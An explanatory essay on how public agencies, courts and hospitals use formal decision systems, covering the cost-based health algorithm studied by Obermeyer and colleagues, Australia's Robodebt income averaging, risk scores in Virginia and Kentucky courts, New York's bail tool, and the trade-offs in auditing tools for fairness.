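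## Decision systems in use by public agencies, courts and hospitals

Public agencies, courts and hospitals already use formal systems to help decide who gets extra medical care, who waits in jail for trial and who owes the government money. Most of these systems are far simpler than a language model, and some apply rules that a clerk could apply by hand. In several well-documented failures, the calculation was consistent, and the problem was what it predicted, the information it used, or how people acted on the result.

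### Patients ranked by cost

Many American health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined an algorithm that was typical of the industry and affected millions of patients. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients.

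The algorithm scored patients by the predicted cost of their care rather than by how ill they were. Because Black patients had less access to care, health systems spent less on them than on white patients with the same needs, so the algorithm scored Black patients too low.

Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes. One sees a specialist every month, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other lives far from a clinic and can't take time off work, and his care costs $5,000. An algorithm that ranks patients by predicted cost would put the first ahead of the second for extra help, such as calls from a nurse, even if it predicted both costs exactly. Such predictions might help a finance department plan next year's budget, but they are a poor guide to who needs that help.

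Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a programme with 1,000 places, 288 more places would go to Black patients instead of to healthier people.

This calculation shows who would get the extra help but not how much it would improve anyone's health, and the sickest patients are not always the ones who would benefit most. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, describe a similar mistake in criminal justice, where agencies often allocate social programmes by a person's risk of crime instead of by how much the programme would reduce that risk.

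A hospital could use the same records and statistical method to predict illness instead of cost, but it would still need a good measure of illness. Counting diagnoses, for example, could miss people who seldom see a doctor, which would repeat part of the original problem.

### A year's wages spread evenly

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used the Robodebt scheme to look for people who had been overpaid social security benefits. By law, many of these benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The government instead spread the earnings an employer had reported to the tax office evenly over the period of employment the employer gave, which was often the whole year. This method relied on the false premise that people earned the same amount every fortnight of that period.

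A simplified benefit shows how this created false debts. Suppose a person with no income gets A$500 a fortnight, and the payment falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She earns A$1,200 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, which is too much to qualify, and claims the benefit for the other 13, when she earns nothing.

| | Actual earnings per fortnight | Correct benefit | Averaged earnings | Benefit based on the average |
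| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 fortnights in work | A$1,200 | A$0 | A$600 | A$250 |
| 13 fortnights out of work | A$0 | A$500 | A$600 | A$250 |

She reported her income correctly and received the right amount, A$6,500. Under the averaged figures, she appears to have been overpaid A$250 in each fortnight out of work and to owe A$3,250. A 10% penalty, which the scheme could add, would bring the demand to A$3,575.

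The same averages would have entitled her to A$250 in each fortnight she worked, cancelling the debt exactly. But the scheme looked for overpayments, and she had claimed nothing in those fortnights.

Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year in which tax and benefit records disagreed, according to the royal commission's overview in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact dates and payments. The plan for Robodebt was 866,857 reviews over its first three financial years, and the scheme left recipients to disprove the averaged figures.

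Many people had little chance of doing so. The department sent letters to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. It left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Some had to account for earnings from five years before, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Others went online and confirmed their annual earnings without being warned that the program would average them. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the first online version of the scheme.

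The Federal Court of Australia said in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The judge thought it should have been obvious that many benefit recipients work casually or intermittently and earn different amounts each fortnight. Some people did owe money, but an average could not identify them. The commission concluded that the scheme had "traumatised" people "on the off-chance they might owe money".

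The government accepted such a weak premise partly because it wanted to save money. It expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion and that some people went without food or took their own lives because of it.

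People affected by the scheme are still receiving compensation. In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia (2026) set aside its approval of the 2021 settlement and approved a new one. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the government will pay A$475 million on top of the roughly A$112 million distributed in 2022. An equal split of the new money among the roughly 125,000 people who registered would give each about A$3,800.

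### A sentencing score in Virginia

A system with a reasonable aim and correct records can still achieve little if the people who receive its advice have other aims. In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free prison beds, it also set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and planned to use a risk score to choose them.

The state introduced the score in all its courts in July 2002. It added up points for facts such as age, sex, employment and criminal record, and covered people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud who would otherwise have faced jail or prison. If someone scored below a cut-off, a box was ticked on the judge's cover sheet to recommend an alternative punishment, though the judge could ignore the recommendation.

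*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares people whose risk scores were just below the cut-off for a recommended lighter sentence with people just above it. The two groups should be much alike apart from the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people who received one avoided jail or prison or got the shorter term it allowed.

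To estimate the score's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac used Virginia's records to compare how sentences changed after its introduction for eligible offenders and for offenders whom the score didn't cover. Suppose the share of eligible offenders sent to jail or prison fell from 70% to 66% after a court adopted a score. If the share also fell from 80% to 76% among offenders whom the score didn't cover, something else probably caused both declines, and the best estimate of the score's effect is zero. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the score. The state's detailed records of sentencing policy support this assumption, because they show no other major changes at the time.

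The score did not change the overall rate of imprisonment or the average sentence for nonviolent offenders. Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, and the two effects cancelled out. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, although imprisoning riskier people should have reduced it. Judges also appeared to use the score less over time.

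Part of the explanation is that the score rated young people as high risk, while judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. After judges began receiving the score, young defendants' chance of going to jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. In a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation, it rose by 15 points. By overriding the score, judges limited the harm to young people but also gave up much of the score's potential to prevent crime.

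Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier studies, including Kleinberg and colleagues' study of bail in New York, may have counted some of judges' deliberate leniency as poor prediction, which complicates the case for replacing judges with algorithms. The objection is weaker for bail than for sentencing because New York's law gave judges a narrower aim in bail decisions, but they may still have hesitated to jail a teenager.

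The researchers also found that prison made high-risk people less likely to reoffend for up to seven years after sentencing. This counts against the possibility that prison increased their reoffending and so offset the benefit of locking them up. Weak predictions are a more plausible part of the explanation. Even under ideal conditions, the researchers' models accounted for less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended.

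Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that racial disparities in sentencing grew across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. Disparities did grow in the courts where judges responded most to the score. Black defendants in those courts had higher scores on average, and they also received harsher sentences than white defendants with the same score.

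Virginia used a separate score for sex offenders that could only raise the maximum recommended sentence, by 50%, 100% or 300%. The state wanted longer sentences for high-risk offenders, but average sentences fell after it introduced the score. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores made judges more willing to be lenient, because they could partly blame the score if the offender reoffended. In interviews, many judges said they faced worse consequences for releasing someone who went on to reoffend than for jailing someone who would not have.

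In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) also report no detectable gains in public safety or reductions in imprisonment.

### The same prediction with a new recommendation

The economist Alex Albright used a change in Kentucky's bail law to study this sharing of blame more directly. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the points score the state used from March 2011. Judges saw whether a defendant's risk was low (0–5 points), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24), but not the exact score.

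In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk. The risk score stayed the same, so better predictions were unlikely to explain any sudden change in how judges treated moderate-risk defendants.

Suppose two defendants both get 7 points for a pending case and 2 points each for a past failure to appear in court, an earlier misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug abuse. The first has a verified means of support, so his total is 13 and the judge sees "moderate". The second does not, which adds one point, so his total is 14 and the judge sees "high". The labels are the same before and after June 2011, but the new law adds a recommendation for the first defendant only.

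Albright compared how judges treated people on each side of this line before and after the law. According to McKay, lenient decisions rose by 50% for people just below the line and did not change for those just above it. Albright's own paper gives a lower figure of 30 to 40%, but either figure would mean that the recommendation itself had a large effect, at least near the line.

Albright's explanation is again political cover. Once the law recommended release, judges could say they had followed the legislature. Caution may be safer for a judge, but it harms defendants. McKay describes a Kentucky man who spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he couldn't pay $7,500.

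This influence could make judges harsher or more lenient. McKay notes that in another setting, new recommendations increased the detention of immigrants. A legislature can therefore change how harsh judges are without giving them better information.

The effect of a tool can also fade. Ludwig and Mullainathan, citing Megan Stevenson's 2018 research on Kentucky, report that decisions returned to their old patterns within a few years. In a policy brief on both states, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) write that the effects of these tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

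### Systems with better results

Some deployments have gone better. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a randomised trial of a predictive policing tool, which forecasts where crimes are likely to happen so that police can patrol there. The tool helped reduce crime without increasing total arrests or changing the racial mix of those arrested.

Residents benefit directly from less crime, but crime records, like rearrest records, depend on where police patrol. Extra patrols might prevent burglaries but also lead police to record more minor offences, so counts of crime and arrests can't fully measure how patrols affect a neighbourhood.

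Their most detailed example is a bail tool that their own research centre at the University of Chicago helped to build. New York City adopted it in November 2019 to replace one it had used since 2003. The designers used machine learning to estimate how many points to give each fact about a defendant, but presented the result as a simple weighted sum so that people could see how each fact affected the total.

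| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share the old tool recommended for release | 32% | 41% |
| Share the new tool recommended for release | 83.9% | 83.5% |

The new tool recommended release for far more people and removed the racial gap in recommendations. The city set the tool's cut-offs by estimating how many more people judges could release without raising the rate of missed court dates. This approach depended on the tool being good at identifying the few defendants most likely to miss court.

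Judges still made the decisions, and although the recommendations were nearly equal, the decisions favoured white defendants by 3 percentage points. That is smaller than the old tool's 9-point gap, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 9-point gap was in recommendations and the 3-point gap was in judges' decisions.

These figures don't show how many people the tool kept out of jail or how many of them returned to court. A before-and-after comparison would be especially hard to interpret because New York State restricted cash bail in January 2020 and the pandemic disrupted the courts two months later. The tool's builders also had an interest in presenting it favourably. The figures are good evidence that designers can remove a disparity from a tool's advice, but weaker evidence that defendants benefited.

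People and machines have worked together better in some medical studies. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a 1999 study in which radiologists diagnosed breast cancer better with the help of a program that displayed its results in a form they were used to. In a 2020 study, researchers tried several ways of displaying an algorithm's output and found a combination of doctor and algorithm that diagnosed better than either alone. Judges got much less help with the Virginia score, which ranked offenders but didn't show how likely any of them were to reoffend.

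Formal methods should help most when the objective is simple and people can check the facts before acting. Kidney exchange nearly meets both conditions. It arranges for two families to swap donors when each has a relative who is willing to donate a kidney but is a poor biological match for the patient. Suppose the Adams family could swap with the Bakers, the Bakers with the Clarks, and the Clarks with the Davises. A coordinator who starts by pairing the Bakers with the Clarks arranges two transplants and leaves the other two families without a swap. A program that checks every combination would pair the Adamses with the Bakers and the Clarks with the Davises, for four transplants.

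A kidney exchange program aims to maximise the number of transplants, which is close to what the patients want. Doctors can test each match before surgery, so a false assumption in the program is less likely to hurt anyone. The exchange still has to decide who goes first when not everyone can get a kidney, and a program that maximises the number of transplants may keep passing over patients who are hard to match.

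### One error that reaches everyone

A consistent system repeats its mistakes, and an automated one can repeat them quickly. After September 2016, Robodebt sent out as many notices in a week as the number of files staff used to review in a year.

But consistency also makes such an error easier to find. An auditor could have tested Robodebt by inventing one person who worked for half the year and comparing the debt it calculated with the correct debt, which was zero. The law and the person's payslips determined what she should have received, so the test needed no control group. The uniform method also made the harm easier to correct. Once the government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could refund or cancel debts as a class, without waiting for each person to appeal.

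Errors scattered across many people's decisions are harder to trace. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite research on Louisiana judges, who gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. Researchers could detect this only by averaging over many cases. A teenager who got a longer sentence after a defeat could not prove that football was the reason, and no court could recalculate every affected sentence. Researchers have also documented racial discrimination by employers by sending them matched job applications, but Ludwig and Mullainathan report that it changed little over two decades.

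They conclude that it is easier to improve an algorithm than a person, but Robodebt suggests that this depends on who controls the algorithm. The government's own lawyers warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income might not be consistent with the law. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, publicly questioned the method in 2017, according to the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. When a tribunal rejected averaged debts, the department corrected those cases but kept averaging in others. In August 2018, outside solicitors drafted an opinion that the method was unlawful, but the department never had it finalised. The government did not stop relying on averages alone until November 2019, after people had taken it to the Federal Court.

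The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments tell people when they automate decisions, explain the process in plain language and give people a clear way to seek review. It also recommended that they open their rules and algorithms to independent experts, and suggested giving a public body the power to audit such systems for accuracy and fairness. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that in the United States, makers of new medicines must run trials before selling them, but companies that sell algorithms to courts don't have to. Some vendors also keep their formulas secret, so a defendant can't check whether her score is right.

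An auditor with full access still needs a standard to audit against. Journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Another test of fairness is whether the same rating means the same risk in both groups. If the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can pass both tests. Suppose that, in both groups, 60% of people rated high risk and 10% of people rated low risk reoffend. The group with the higher reoffending rate must then have a larger share of its members rated high risk, and more of its members who don't reoffend will be wrongly rated high risk, as a proportion of all those who don't.

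| | Group A (100 people) | Group B (100 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People rated high risk | 80 | 20 |
| People rated high risk who do not reoffend | 32 | 8 |
| Share of all non-reoffenders rated high risk | 32 of 50 (64%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

A high rating means the same thing in both groups, but a person in group A who would never reoffend is more than six times as likely to receive one as a similar person in the other group. Human judges face the same conflict, although it is harder to see in their notes. An audit can measure both kinds of unfairness, but a legislature or court has to decide which matters more.

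### The successes that nobody reports

Failures attract more attention than routine successes. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and failures, includes Virginia's sentencing score because the score did not lower imprisonment. A hospital whose warning system works as planned has no incident to submit, and nobody files a report each time an official miscalculates a benefit by hand. A count of incidents therefore can't show whether automated systems do worse than the people they replace.

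Suppose agencies use 1,000 algorithms, of which 200 help people, 50 harm them and the rest make little difference. If journalists report on 80% of the harmful ones and 2% of the helpful ones, readers will see 40 failures and 4 successes, even though the helpful algorithms outnumber the harmful ones by four to one.

Published evaluations can overstate the benefits of decision tools. Agencies and vendors prefer to publicise tools that seem to work, and an agency may adopt a tool just after an unusually bad year. Suppose a county normally has about 6 deaths a year of children known to social services, but has 12 in one year. The number will probably fall the next year whatever the county does, and people could easily credit a new risk score for the fall.

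No list exists of every decision system used in American criminal justice, where agencies mostly report data voluntarily. Researchers would have a fairer sample if they could follow all the systems on such a list. By 2021, places with a combined population of over 66 million used the Public Safety Assessment, the bail tool tested in Dane County, and courts in 28 states used risk scores in sentencing. Yet when Stevenson and Doleac published their first results in 2019, they could find only a few studies of the effects of such tools in practice.
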